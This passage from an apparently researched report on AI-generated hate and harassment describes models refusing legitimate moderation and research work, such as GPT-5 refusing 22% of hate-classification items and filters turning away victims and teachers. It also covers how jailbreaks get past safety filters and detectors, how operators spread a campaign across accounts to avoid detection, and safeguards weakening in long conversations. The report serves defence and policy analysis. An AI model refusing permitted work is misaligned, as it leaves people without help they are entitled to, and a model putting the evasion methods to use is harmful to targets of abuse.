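| More hate in online comments | 0.51 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 2 |
| Depressive symptoms | 1.11 | 0.80 to 1.42 | 2 |
| Life satisfaction | −0.19 | −0.28 to −0.09 | 3 |

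The first five rows show effects of exposure, while the figure for life satisfaction is only a correlation. Most of the ranges are wide, and several rows combine only two or three results. The large effect on depressive symptoms comes from only two experiments and needs more evidence.

Madriaza and colleagues found that support for hateful content or political violence did not increase after exposure to hateful content. However, the experiments had between 69 and 1,112 participants, too few to detect an effect on one reader in 10,000, which might still be serious if millions of people saw the material. Exposure was associated with violent behaviour offline, but this may be because violent people look for more hateful content.

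The result for online comments gives some reason to doubt the sceptics. If hateful comments lead people to write more of them, a machine-written post could increase the amount of hate even when few people see it. According to research that Madriaza and colleagues cite, people who often come across hate also become less sensitive to it and intervene less. A large volume of hateful comments might therefore leave the target with fewer defenders.

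These studies mostly compare people who saw some hateful content with people who saw none. They don't show how much harm the hundredth post adds, so we can't use them to judge how the public would be affected if hateful text became easier to produce.

### What a flood of abuse does to its target

The sceptical argument is about demand, but the targets of hate campaigns receive abuse without seeking it. The best-documented case is the journalist Maria Ressa, who founded the Philippine news site Rappler. In *Maria Ressa*, Posetti, Maynard and Bontcheva studied the abuse she received on Facebook and Twitter between 2016 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released. According to the broadcaster VOA, their data included more than 400,000 tweets and 57,000 Facebook posts and comments.

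At one point Ressa recorded more than 90 hateful messages an hour on Facebook. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports about 2,000 "ugly" comments a day on her public page. Almost 60% of the attacks that the researchers analysed were on her credibility as a journalist, and over 40% were personal. Her page had about 14 attacking comments for every supportive one, so a visitor would have seen what looked like a hostile majority. Harassment of one person can therefore also work as propaganda, because her comment section is small enough for a campaign to fill.

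Rappler increased its security and, because there were too many attacks to pursue each one, recorded every threat in case it needed the evidence later. Ressa called the effect on her the easiest part to deal with. Posetti and colleagues conclude that the abuse helped prepare the ground for her prosecution. But the country's president had publicly condemned her, and the authorities issued ten arrest warrants against her in less than two years, so one can't attribute the damage to the number of comments alone.

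*Tipping point* (Posetti, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 641 women in 119 countries, including journalists, activists and writers. Of those who answered the question about personal effects, 24% said that a doctor or other professional had diagnosed or treated them for anxiety or depression linked to online violence, and 13% reported post-traumatic stress disorder. To avoid abuse, 41% censored themselves on social media, and 19% did so at work. One journalist resigned and wrote that she was living on rice porridge.

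The share of women journalists who censored themselves on social media rose from 30% in a 2020 survey to 45% in a similar survey in 2025. UN Women Australia's *Seven in ten women human rights defenders, activists and journalists* reports that 42% of the women journalists linked online violence to harm offline, more than double the share in 2020. The two surveys covered overlapping groups but not the same people, and women who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to respond. The surveys also don't show whether AI contributed to the increase. Nearly one in four of the women surveyed in 2025 had experienced AI-assisted abuse, but that figure includes faked images, and nobody measured the effect of machine-written messages separately.

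The survey covered threats, stalking, the publication of private details and sexual images as well as hateful text. Its published figures don't relate the harm to the number of messages a woman received, so it is an inference, though a strong one, that many messages hurt more than a few. Research on cyberbullying also suggests this for direct attacks. Madriaza and colleagues cite a study in which young victims were 2.35 times as likely as others to harm themselves, but this is a correlation, and bullies may pick on children who are already struggling.

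### The same 2,000 texts used in two ways

Suppose someone has a model write 2,000 hateful posts and scatters them across a platform the size of Twitter in 2022. Tonneau and colleagues' figures imply about 78 million tweets a day, so the new posts raise that day's hateful tweets by 0.9%. If each gets ten views, 20,000 people see one, which is more views than the posts would get if they all went to one person's inbox. But someone who reads 200 random tweets a day already sees about 210 hateful ones a year, and seeing one of these posts adds one more. That post may still hurt a reader who belongs to the group it attacks. It is unlikely to change many opinions, since the effects of even a long conversation with a persuasive AI fade quickly.

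Suppose the same 2,000 texts go to one journalist. At ten seconds each, they take five and a half hours to read. She can't safely ignore them, because one may come from a person who knows where she lives, and the machine-written messages make that one harder to find. A filter that removes 90% still leaves 200. If she closes her inbox, sources can't reach her either, and someone who wanted to silence her has partly succeeded.

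The harm probably doesn't rise in proportion to the number of threats. Going from no threats to 50 may be worse than going from 1,950 to 2,000. It might also help the target to learn that one person with a program sent them all, although users of /pol/ had trouble working that out.

Propaganda is limited by the share of texts that reach a reader. A model lets each person produce more texts, but output was seldom what held propagandists back, and the extra posts will probably be read less than the earlier ones. The main exceptions are small forums and comment sections, where a few dozen posts can dominate the discussion.

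Effort used to limit harassment. The abuse of Ressa took many people, some of them apparently organised, but with a model, one person with a grudge can produce as much text in an afternoon. The obstacle is then delivery. If accounts cost $1 and last for 50 messages, as in the earlier example, writing 2,000 messages costs about 14 cents and sending them costs $40. If the platform stops each account after five messages, sending them costs $400.

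## What model developers can do

A company that hosts its own model can stop hateful text before anyone posts it. It can act at several points, from training the model to closing the accounts of people who misuse it. Developers have published much more about how well these measures work against weapons and cyberattacks than against hate, so any estimate of how well they work against hate relies partly on inference.

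### Refusal training

Developers first train the model itself on harmful requests paired with the replies they want, usually a refusal or a safe alternative, until it responds the same way to requests it has never seen. They also include harmless requests on the same subjects so that the model doesn't learn to refuse anything that sounds unpleasant.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports how often the model gave harmful replies to harmful requests and how often it refused harmless ones. The harmful requests covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy in seven languages. Through the API, the connection that programs use, and with no system prompt, 5.33% of replies to these requests were harmful, and the model refused none of the harmless requests. In the consumer app, where Anthropic's system prompt includes safety instructions, 0.47% of replies were harmful, and the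 model refused 0.34% of the harmless requests. The system prompt therefore cut harmful replies by a factor of 11 while slightly increasing refusals of harmless requests.

Someone who wants bulk text would probably use the API, where the customer chooses the system prompt, so the higher failure rate is more relevant. That rate overstates the risk in practice because Anthropic graded strictly and ran the tests without the monitoring it adds in normal service. Anthropic gives no separate figure for hate content.

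Anthropic described its tests of Claude Opus 5 on hateful content but gave no numbers. The model cited law or research in response to extremist claims more often than its predecessor did. Across several subjects, its failures were concentrated in requests that presented the text as fiction, role-play or a mock-up. Similarly, Fable 5.1 was slightly more willing than an earlier model to voice an extremist persona when the request was presented as an academic or historical exercise. Novelists and teachers give these reasons honestly, so a developer can't train the model to refuse every request that comes with them.

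Models can also refuse the wrong part of a campaign. In a simulated influence operation, Fable 5.1 helped with the messages but refused to produce the posting schedule and account histories that would have made the accounts look independent. Those refusals would inconvenience a propagandist, but they wouldn't stop a harasser who only wants the text.

Safeguards are also weaker in long conversations. Anthropic's reviewers saw Fable 5.1 relax limits it had set earlier in an exchange. OpenAI tests its models on a set of long conversations chosen to be difficult, and expects lower scores on it. This weakness matters less for short abusive posts, because each takes only one request.

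Better training can reduce both errors. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refuses fewer harmless ones. But *JailbreaksOverTime* points out that a leading model is slow and expensive to retrain, so its training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Developers therefore need a defense they can update faster.

### Filters on requests and replies

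A filter is a separate program that scores the user's request, the model's reply or both, and blocks the exchange if the score is too high. The developer can update the filter without changing the model.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared four versions of the filters Anthropic uses against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The oldest version checked requests and replies separately, so it could pass a reply that looked innocent to anyone who didn't know the question. The later ones score the reply together with the request. The newest also saves computing. It first checks every exchange using signals the model produces internally while it writes, which takes very little computation, and sends only the most suspicious 5.5% to a slower filter.

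Red-teamers tried to build jailbreaks that would get a model to answer eight weapons questions. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Filter | Relative computing cost | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and reply checked separately | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
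| Reply checked together with request | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, using internal signals | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The newest version refused 0.05% of requests, and some of those refusals were presumably correct. An earlier published version refused 0.38%, nearly eight times as many. The saving in computing is also large and certain. The gain in security is less certain. At the oldest version's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four high-risk jailbreaks, so even without any improvement, testers would find one or none by chance about 12% of the time.

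Experts can still get past these filters. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports a jailbreak that got 92% to 100% of a set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest filter on three models, while reducing the models' abilities by less than 5%. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside their bounty programme had also beaten the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools. If Shen and colleagues' findings from 2023 still hold, most people who share jailbreaks are amateurs, so filters of this quality would probably stop most of them until an expert posted a working jailbreak.

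These results don't show how well the same design would work on hateful content. Anthropic trains the filters on artificial examples that it generates from written rules, so it could write rules about hateful content and train another filter. It is doubtful that the refusal rate would stay at 0.05%.

### Why hate is harder to filter

Hateful text is harder to filter than detailed instructions for making a nerve agent. Hardly anyone has an innocent need for those instructions, so a filter can block them and inconvenience few people. Hateful text has many legitimate uses, and the words can be identical to those in a hate campaign even though the purpose is different. A history teacher may want to explain a piece of wartime propaganda, and a novelist may need realistic dialogue for a bigoted character. Moderators have to classify hateful posts. Someone who has received abuse may paste it into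 a chatbot and ask whether to go to the police.

General filters make more mistakes when harmless requests contain alarming words. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested one on requests that researchers had designed to look dangerous without being so. The filter wrongly flagged 4% of the harmless ones. That is 80 times the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's weapons filter refused, though the comparison is unfair to the general filter because most ordinary traffic looks nothing like those requests. But teachers and moderators who work with hateful material send such requests all the time.

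Models that can write hate content sometimes refuse to help counter it. In *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), researchers asked GPT-5 to judge whether combinations of images and text were hateful. It refused 261 times (22% of cases), including some where the material condemned hate. They then built a system in which one AI agent explained the innocent reading of each item, and the refusal rate fell to 6.5%. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines requests to rewrite abusive text in neutral language. Such requests necessarily contain abuse, so the paper counts a refusal as false unless the instruction itself asks for something harmful.

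Hate-speech detectors have the same difficulty. Tonneau and colleagues found that detectors misclassified tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. A developer using such a detector as a filter would therefore block some people who were reporting or studying abuse.

Harassment can be hard to recognise because a message that frightens its target may contain no slur. *Guardians and Offenders* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 372 studies of language models and harmful text. Most dealt with slurs, stereotypes and profanity, which are easier to label, and harassment had received less attention despite being common.

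A developer can catch more misuse by accepting more false alarms. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it chose an unusually wide one for cyberattacks when it released Claude Fable 5, so the filter blocked many harmless requests from programmers. Blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes a company statement that more than 95% of sessions never triggered this. Such a wide margin is easier to justify for cyberattacks than for hate, because a missed hate request yields one more insult, while a false alarm may turn away a victim.

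Developers could block fewer legitimate users by relaxing filters for those they have vetted. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it let some customers use its models without the weapons filters after checking their organisation, security and compliance with its rules. A moderation company or a university could get similar access for hateful text, but a novelist or a target of abuse would find it much harder to qualify.

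### Retraining detectors as jailbreaks change

A jailbreak detector avoids some of these problems because it looks for attempts to get around the model's training, whatever the subject. A teacher who quotes propaganda doesn't normally need a jailbreak, so the detector is unlikely to flag them. Jailbreaks change, though, so the detector may miss new ones.

To measure this, *JailbreaksOverTime* assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Around 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen, Chen and colleagues' collection, after the researchers removed many entries that weren't reusable or were mislabeled. The other 3,000 were daily samples of 76 jailbreaks from a prompt-sharing website, weighted by users' votes. The researchers added a different harmful request to each jailbreak that lacked one, drawing partly on Shen and colleagues' list of forbidden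 questions, which includes hate speech. The harmless requests came from real conversations with a chatbot.

The researchers trained a detector on the first month and tested it on the later months, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged one harmless request in 1,000. It missed 0.2% of the jailbreaks at first and 5.5% by the last month, averaging 4.2% over the period.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week on its own labels for that week's requests, because paying people to label every request would be too expensive. This reduced the average share of missed jailbreaks to 0.3%, as good as retraining with human labels. Retraining once a month worked equally well in the final month. The detector was a modified open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to retrain on a single graphics processor.

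The method depends on having enough human labels at the start. With only one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a 1% false-alarm rate, slightly more than the 2.0% missed by a detector that was never retrained. A detector trained on its own wrong labels can repeat those errors. Retraining only on the most uncertain half of the data to save money also cancelled the benefit.

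A rise from 0.2% to 5.5% matters for bulk use because the errors aren't random. If a detector misses one jailbreak, a program can submit that jailbreak thousands of times. Real jailbreaks may also change faster than those in the data. Only 76 jailbreaks accounted for most of the samples, so many texts recurred from week to week, and the researchers assumed that nobody was rewriting jailbreaks to get past the detector.

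The detector missed most jailbreaks that were unlike any it had seen. Among software-generated jailbreaks that produced harmful replies, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of another. The researchers therefore designed a second check that tests what a jailbreak does, regardless of its style. When a reply is harmful, the system separates the reusable part of the request from the specific question and tries that part with ten other harmful questions on a small model. If the new replies cover at least five kinds of harm, the system treats the request as a jailbreak.

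The check caught 51% and 79% of the successful new attacks. On the ordinary data, it found 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful replies, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. That rate is too high for automatic blocking, but the researchers suggest using the check to flag new jailbreaks for an analyst, who can add them to the detector's training data.

This second check can miss prompts used in hate campaigns, which need to work on only one subject. It tests for five kinds of harm, so the system would treat a prompt that produces racist text but nothing about weapons or self-harm as a one-off and let it through. The researchers also left single-purpose prompts out of their data because they were interested in jailbreaks that work on any subject.

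### Patterns across an account

Developers often can't tell from a single request whether a user is a novelist or a harasser, but even a poor filter can provide a lot of evidence when applied to many requests from the same account.

Suppose a filter flags half of all requests for hateful text and 0.5% of everything else. One flag would not justify closing an account, because hateful requests are so rare that most flags would be false alarms.

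Now take two accounts that send 1,000 requests each. The number of flags to expect is:

**expected flags = number of requests × share of requests flagged**

An ordinary user gets about 5 flags and someone producing hate gets about 500. If the developer reviews every account with more than 50 flags, it will find the second account and almost certainly not review the first. The same filter can separate the two users because flags add up over many requests.

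The calculation assumes that an ordinary user's false alarms are spread evenly, which isn't true of a moderator. A moderation company that classifies 1,000 hateful posts might collect as many flags as a campaign. The developer can tell them apart by checking whether the hate is in the requests or the replies. A moderator submits hateful posts and gets short labels back, while a campaign may send bland instructions and get hateful text back. Novelists are harder to distinguish from a campaign because the replies they get may also be hateful, but they rarely need 1,000 short messages aimed at one living person.

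An operator can divide the work among several accounts. If each sent 50 requests, they would still average 25 flags per account, compared with 0.25 for an ordinary user. An account that sent only two requests would hardly stand out, but the operator would need 5,000 accounts to send 10,000 requests. At Musser's average of $6.84 to replace an account, each request would cost $3.42, nearly eight times his estimated cost of a post by a human writer. Operators sometimes ask for many comments in one request, as OpenAI saw in the group that produced antisemitic posts, so a developer should count the hateful texts in the replies as well as the requests. It can also look for accounts that share payment details or send nearly identical instructions.

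OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that analyse what users write and how they behave. OpenAI doesn't publish how many hate campaigns these systems detect or how many innocent users they flag. The systems also reduce users' privacy, because OpenAI has to keep and analyse records of their conversations to find patterns.

Account review can also be too slow. A program that receives one reply a second collects 1,000 messages in about 17 minutes. If an analyst reviews the account the next morning, the developer can prevent a second campaign, but a harasser already has enough text for the first. Automatically pausing the account after a certain number of flags would stop the harasser sooner, and it would do less damage than a permanent ban if the user turned out to be a moderator.

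### Closing accounts and warning other companies

OpenAI's rules prohibit threats, intimidation and harassment, and also prohibit attempts to bypass its safeguards. The second rule lets the company act against repeated jailbreaking without first deciding whether the output is hate speech. The far-right users whom Molas and Lopes observed complained about bans, which suggests that bans discourage at least some people. Legitimate customers can lose their work if they are banned by mistake, so a developer that bans accounts automatically also needs people to review appeals.

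Closing accounts has less effect on a determined operator. By Musser's figures, switching to an open-weight model becomes cheaper long before closures make machine-written text as expensive as human writing. A banned user can also go to another company that doesn't know about the ban.

Companies can reduce this problem by sharing what they find. OpenAI says it publishes case studies so that other companies and the public can recognise similar threats, and notes that one operator may use several AI models at different stages. A useful warning would include the web addresses and account names an operation uses, examples of its instructions, and any jailbreak it relied on. Some of the jailbreaks in Shen and colleagues' tests worked on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A company could add a new jailbreak reported by another company to its detector's next weekly training run.

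Public case studies are too slow for that purpose. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered activity going back to the previous December, and a jailbreak used then might have spread widely or stopped working before the report came out. Companies could share information privately within hours, but this raises difficult questions about customers' data. A company that passed on names could get an innocent person banned by every company that received them. Sharing only the text of jailbreaks carries much less of that risk and would still help every recipient update its filters.

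### Private reports, bounties and public posting

Developers also depend on outsiders to tell them about jailbreaks. A red-teamer can report one privately, submit it for a reward, or post it publicly.

Bounty programmes usually require secrecy, and participants in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic has paid for jailbreaks of its weapons filters. In May 2025, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, the company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public sites, provided they concerned biological threats. It has also paid outside firms to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks. With Claude Fable 5, it opened a programme for jailbreaks that enable cyberattacks, run through HackerOne, a website that handles such reports.

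Anthropic's draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks helps explain why hate is absent from these offers. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. If the first score is zero, the rating stops there and the jailbreak counts as merely informational. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that revealed a particular software flaw in 2021 would have been serious, but one that reveals the same flaw today would score zero because every scanner can already find it.

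Anthropic intends the scale only for cyberattacks. If the same reasoning were applied to hate content, nearly every jailbreak would rank at the bottom, because people can write insults themselves and thousands of altered open-weight models will write them on request. That ranking is sensible for a single text, but it doesn't account for volume, which is the main thing a jailbreak gives a harasser.

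People who favour publicity argue that it forces companies to act. FAR.AI's experience with a developer that had no plans to fix a reported jailbreak supports them. Other people may also already have a jailbreak that its finder keeps secret. *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11*, by the bounty programme 0DIN, says that the programme already held 11 jailbreaks when one for Claude Fable 5 became public. 0DIN has an interest in making jailbreaks sound common, but its claim is consistent with the case of the Discord group that kept a family of prompts off public sites for months. Defenders can also use posted jailbreaks, and the detector in *JailbreaksOverTime* learned almost entirely from texts that people had put online.

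The argument against publicizing a jailbreak is that readers can use it before the developer fixes it. In 2023, popular jailbreaks spread faster than OpenAI updated GPT-3.5. A developer can change a filter much sooner than it can change a model, but the fix may block only the exact wording. Anthropic notes that security researchers have long considered responsible disclosure of software flaws beneficial because defenders learn what to repair. A software patch usually fixes the flaw, but many of the jailbreaks that OpenAI had blocked in November 2023 worked again after light rewording.

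The case for publishing hate jailbreaks in full is weak. Skilled operators gain little from it, since they can use an altered open-weight model instead. It most helps impulsive harassers with no technical knowledge, who need a text to copy. Private reporting alone is also unsatisfactory if the developer treats hate as a low priority. A red-teamer can instead send the developer the wording, set a deadline, and then publish which models failed and how often, while withholding the jailbreak. This puts pressure on the developer without helping harassers.

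### Open-weight models

Filters, account records and account closures all require the developer to run the model itself, so the developer of an open-weight model has to do its safety work before release.

A developer can remove unwanted material from the training data, so that the model never learns it and can't reproduce it when somebody strips out the refusals. This suits dangerous technical knowledge, much of which appears in relatively few documents. It suits hate less well, because a model can compose an insult from ordinary words and learns what prejudice sounds like from novels, court reports and history books. Removing all of that would also make the model worse at recognising hate, which moderators need it to do. And anyone can put the material back with further training, the method that Kilcher used for GPT-4chan.

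The developer can also test the model before release, but checking whether it refuses harmful requests, as the usual test does, is a poor guide to how it will behave after release, as the altered Llama model in Tech Against Terrorism's results showed. A more realistic test would first remove the refusals, as an attacker would, and then measure what the model can still do. The result could help a developer decide whether to publish the weights when the concern is weapons. It would hardly help with hate, because any model that writes fluent prose can also write abuse, so a developer that required a pass would never release a model.

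Developers could also try to train a model so that attempts to remove its refusals either fail or damage its other abilities. The altered models on Hugging Face aren't a fair test of this, since ordinary refusal training isn't meant to survive such attempts. But attackers have a large advantage, because they can work on a private copy for as long as they like, with no account to lose, and once one of them succeeds, everyone else can download the result.

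Care before release still matters, because most people use a model without modifying it. Some open-weight models refuse far more than others, as GPT-OSS and Mistral's model did in the follow-up to HateBench. Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers, including people who don't own suitable hardware, can also add the same filters and account checks as any other host.

The developer can publish a safer version of the model, but it cannot fix the copies people have already downloaded, which will keep working.

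## What online platforms and lawmakers can do

The owner of a downloaded model can generate hateful text indefinitely, but usually needs an account on someone else's service to reach readers. The platform can therefore intervene whichever model wrote the text. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia (2026), in *Beyond Spam Bots*, published by a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, tested eight models with adversarial requests. All of them produced some toxic language, at rates from 0.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 20.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An open-weight model with its refusals removed was in the middle at 10%, below GPT-5 at 14.8%. A platform that could block the output of one kind of model would still receive plenty of toxic text from the others.

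### Detecting campaigns by behaviour

Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia advise platforms to look for coordinated accounts rather than judge posts one at a time. Platforms have data on when each account was opened, which device and network it uses, when it is active and whom it replies to. A model can word every message differently, so a search for copied text won't find them, but the messages in a hate campaign still go to the same person. Their paper illustrates a campaign in which five invented personas reply to one another in a planned order over 45 minutes. Each reply might look natural, but it would look unnatural for the same five accounts to repeat the pattern the next day.

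If a platform compares all its users to find accounts that repeatedly reply to the same people, it will find many coincidental matches. Suppose it has a million users, each of whom replies to 10 people a day, picked at random from 100,000. Two users have about a 0.1% chance of replying to the same person on a given day, and about a four-in-a-million chance of doing so on at least three days in a month. But a million users form 500 billion pairs, so about 2 million innocent pairs would match. If the platform instead starts from one person's complaint and compares only the 100 accounts that wrote to her, there are 4,950 pairs, and it should expect 0.02 chance matches. Real users don't pick people at random, though. Supporters of the same football club, for example, may reply to the same players every day. The platform would therefore want further evidence, such as accounts opened in the same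 week.

The evidence that this works comes mainly from campaigns that were caught. Heavy posting helped expose Kilcher's bots, and platforms reportedly removed almost 200 accounts early in the campaign against Takaichi, though they may have found those accounts by other means. Neither case shows how many campaigns go undetected.

An operator can avoid detection by recruiting volunteers who use their own accounts, or by spreading the work over more accounts and more days, which makes the campaign slower and more expensive. Ordinary users can also look coordinated, such as when students share a university's network or a trade union asks all its members to write to a minister at noon. Slowing suspicious accounts until somebody has checked them harms these users less than closing their accounts.

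### Limits on new accounts

A platform can restrict how many strangers a new account may contact. The arithmetic is simple:

**messages sent = accounts × days × messages allowed per account per day**

If a platform limits each account to five messages a day, someone who wants to send a journalist 2,000 messages in one day needs 400 accounts. With 20 accounts, it takes 20 days. The delay gives the platform time to notice and an impulsive harasser time to lose interest. Even a weak barrier helps against the crudest floods, since Kilcher said a login requirement would have stopped his.

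A patient operator can prepare accounts in advance or buy old ones, so limiting what new accounts can do works better against a person acting on a sudden grudge than against a state. Such limits also inconvenience people with good reasons to open a new account, such as someone hiding from a violent former partner. A limit on contacting strangers burdens them less than a limit on all posting, because they can still talk to people who follow them.

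### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Platforms can also ask for evidence that a human is behind an account. A phone number is weak evidence, since one person can have several, and an identity document is stronger. A third method, which researchers call proof of personhood, is designed to avoid revealing a name. An issuer checks once that somebody is a distinct person and gives them a digital credential. The platform learns only that the holder is a person who hasn't already used the credential there. Under a strict limit of one account per person, the harasser in the example above would need 400 people to open 400 accounts.

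In the "hate raids" of 2021, bots filled the chats of Twitch streamers, many of them Black or LGBTQ+, with abuse. The live-streaming site responded by letting streamers limit chat to users with a verified phone number. One number could verify up to five accounts, but a ban on one of them applied to all. The raids show that automated mass abuse was a problem before ChatGPT, but Twitch's response alone doesn't show how much abuse phone checks prevent.

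Identity checks have a poor record of making people more polite online. South Korea required large websites to verify their users from 2007, but its Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding no clear sign that it had reduced illegal posts. In 2011, hackers had stolen the personal data of about 35 million users of two popular Korean sites. However, the rule was meant to make individuals behave better under their own names, and even if it failed at that, it could still stop one person from running hundreds of accounts.

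Paying for a verification badge does not prove who someone is. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because anyone could buy the blue tick that seemed to show a verified identity. People can also sell or lend a genuine credential, and the volunteers in "cyborg propaganda" would pass every check because they are real people.

Compulsory identification would harm dissidents most. Chinese operators who already impersonate and harass critics abroad would have a strong reason to steal a database that linked those critics' accounts to their names. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia suggest a graduated approach, with identity checks in high-risk situations and extra steps for accounts that engage with others in bulk. A user who posts to a few hundred followers could then stay anonymous, but would have to pass an extra check before messaging a thousand strangers.

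### Labels for AI content and suspected bots

A label on AI-made content can be a notice that readers see or a hidden signal that software detects. Both kinds depend on somebody adding them and on the platform preserving and displaying them. Platforms failed to label even the AI-made images, audio and video that Hiller and Maristany de las Casas reported to them. Text is harder to label because a short message has little room for a hidden signal, and rewording can destroy it. Somebody running their own model can also leave the signal out.

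Even a reliable label might do little to help the target of a threat, since a threat marked as AI-generated may still come from someone who means it. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia warn that visible labels may make machine-written propaganda seem normal instead of discrediting it. Labels could also lead readers to dismiss ordinary users as bots, because many people now use AI to correct or translate their own writing.

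Information about the account may be more useful than information about the text. Day, Jezierska and Woodgate (2026) report in *Ignore All Previous Instructions* that when X began to show where accounts were located, several popular accounts that posted about US politics under American-sounding names turned out to be in other countries. Day and colleagues say this changed how users saw the posts, but give no measurement. Users can defeat such a label with software that hides their location, and showing the location of a dissident or an abuse victim could endanger them.

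Day and colleagues mainly discuss users who expose suspected bots themselves by trying to make an account abandon its instructions. Their example is an unverified screenshot in which an account posting Russian propaganda replies with a cupcake recipe. They argue that exposing bots this way breaks the illusion of consensus and does no harm if the account belongs to a person. They don't test how often it works, and they acknowledge that a bot that resists will look more human. They also say it can't replace action by platforms and governments. For the target of a hate campaign, replying to each attacker would be more work and might encourage the attackers.

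### Tools for the person under attack

Platforms can let people mute words, hide replies from new accounts, restrict who may contact them, or give a trusted helper access to a folder of filtered messages. These tools let the person under attack decide what to read, without requiring the platform to decide whether a message is lawful.

Suppose a journalist receives 2,000 hostile messages and 100 genuine ones in a day, and that 1,900 of the hostile messages and 20 of the genuine ones come from accounts less than a month old. If she uses a tool that holds back everything from these new accounts, her inbox shrinks from 2,100 messages to 180. It still contains 100 hostile messages, but she can find the 80 genuine ones. The 20 genuine messages she misses may include the most important, because a confidential source might well open a new account to write to her. A helper would need more than five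 hours to read all 1,920 held messages at ten seconds each, so the tool should also group similar messages and put possible threats first.

Harassers can get around a filter on new accounts by using older ones, which raises the price of each message. The filter also has no effect on propaganda. If a target mutes hostile replies under her post but other readers can still see them, the comment section will look as hostile to them as before. A tool that hides replies from everyone solves that problem, but a politician can use it to hide fair criticism.

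Targets also need to keep evidence of the abuse, as Maria Ressa's news site did, and a mute button that deletes messages would destroy it. An archive would be better, because targets wouldn't have to read the messages but could still give them to the police.

### European Union law

Three EU laws apply to different parts of the problem. *Executive Summary* (van Ginkel, Mehra and colleagues, 2025), the summary of a report for the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, outlines the two that bind platforms. One of these, the Digital Services Act, covers all content that is illegal under EU or national law. It doesn't define hate speech, but a 2008 EU decision requires member states to punish public incitement to violence or hatred based on race, colour, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. Ordinary insults and much of the subtle hate that detectors miss remain lawful.

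Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must give people a way to report illegal content, explain its decisions to remove posts, and let users challenge those decisions. It must suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce the wider risks their services create, so regulators can ask them about coordinated accounts as well as individual posts. The Act applies to a model's developer only if the developer also runs a service the Act covers.

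The terrorist-content regulation is stricter and narrower. A hosting service must remove terrorist content within an hour of an order from a national authority. The definition includes content that incites or glorifies terrorist offences or recruits for a terrorist group, so it would cover a machine-written song that celebrates a massacre, but not a thousand messages calling a journalist vermin. Critics quoted by van Ginkel and colleagues say the one-hour deadline is disproportionately hard on small platforms.

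Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot. Providers must also mark synthetic output, including text, in a machine-readable form. According to *EU AI Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, an AI agent that deals with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it acts, which a swarm of agents posing as independent citizens would fail to do.

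The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, giving providers of systems already on the market more time to meet the marking duty, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. Negotiators had agreed on a new deadline of 2 December 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, so the extension has only just ended and there is hardly any experience of how well marking works. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin to Me*. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes the accompanying code as voluntary.

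The European Commission's *Article 50* also requires deployers, those who use an AI system, to disclose that text is AI-generated if it is published to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. An organisation can't avoid the duty by hiring freelancers, because the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* treats the organisation as the deployer even when contractors operate the system for it.

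These rules would affect very few hate campaigns. The AI Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a deployer, so it doesn't require a man who harasses a former colleague in his spare time to label his messages. Abuse sent to one person also falls outside the rule because it isn't published to inform the public. A propaganda site like DC Weekly would be covered unless it could claim to have an editor, but an operation that already hides its owners is unlikely to label its articles.

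The AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Its introductory text lists the spread of illegal or discriminatory content as an example of such a risk. That could support a demand for better safeguards against mass-produced hate content, but the requirement is far less specific than an order to remove a post.

Criminal law is the main way to deal with individual harassers. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make cyber harassment a crime by June 2027. The offence includes repeated threats, as well as joining with others in public threats or insults likely to cause serious psychological harm. Because the offence concerns conduct towards a person, prosecutors wouldn't have to show that a human wrote each message.

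### UK law and chatbots

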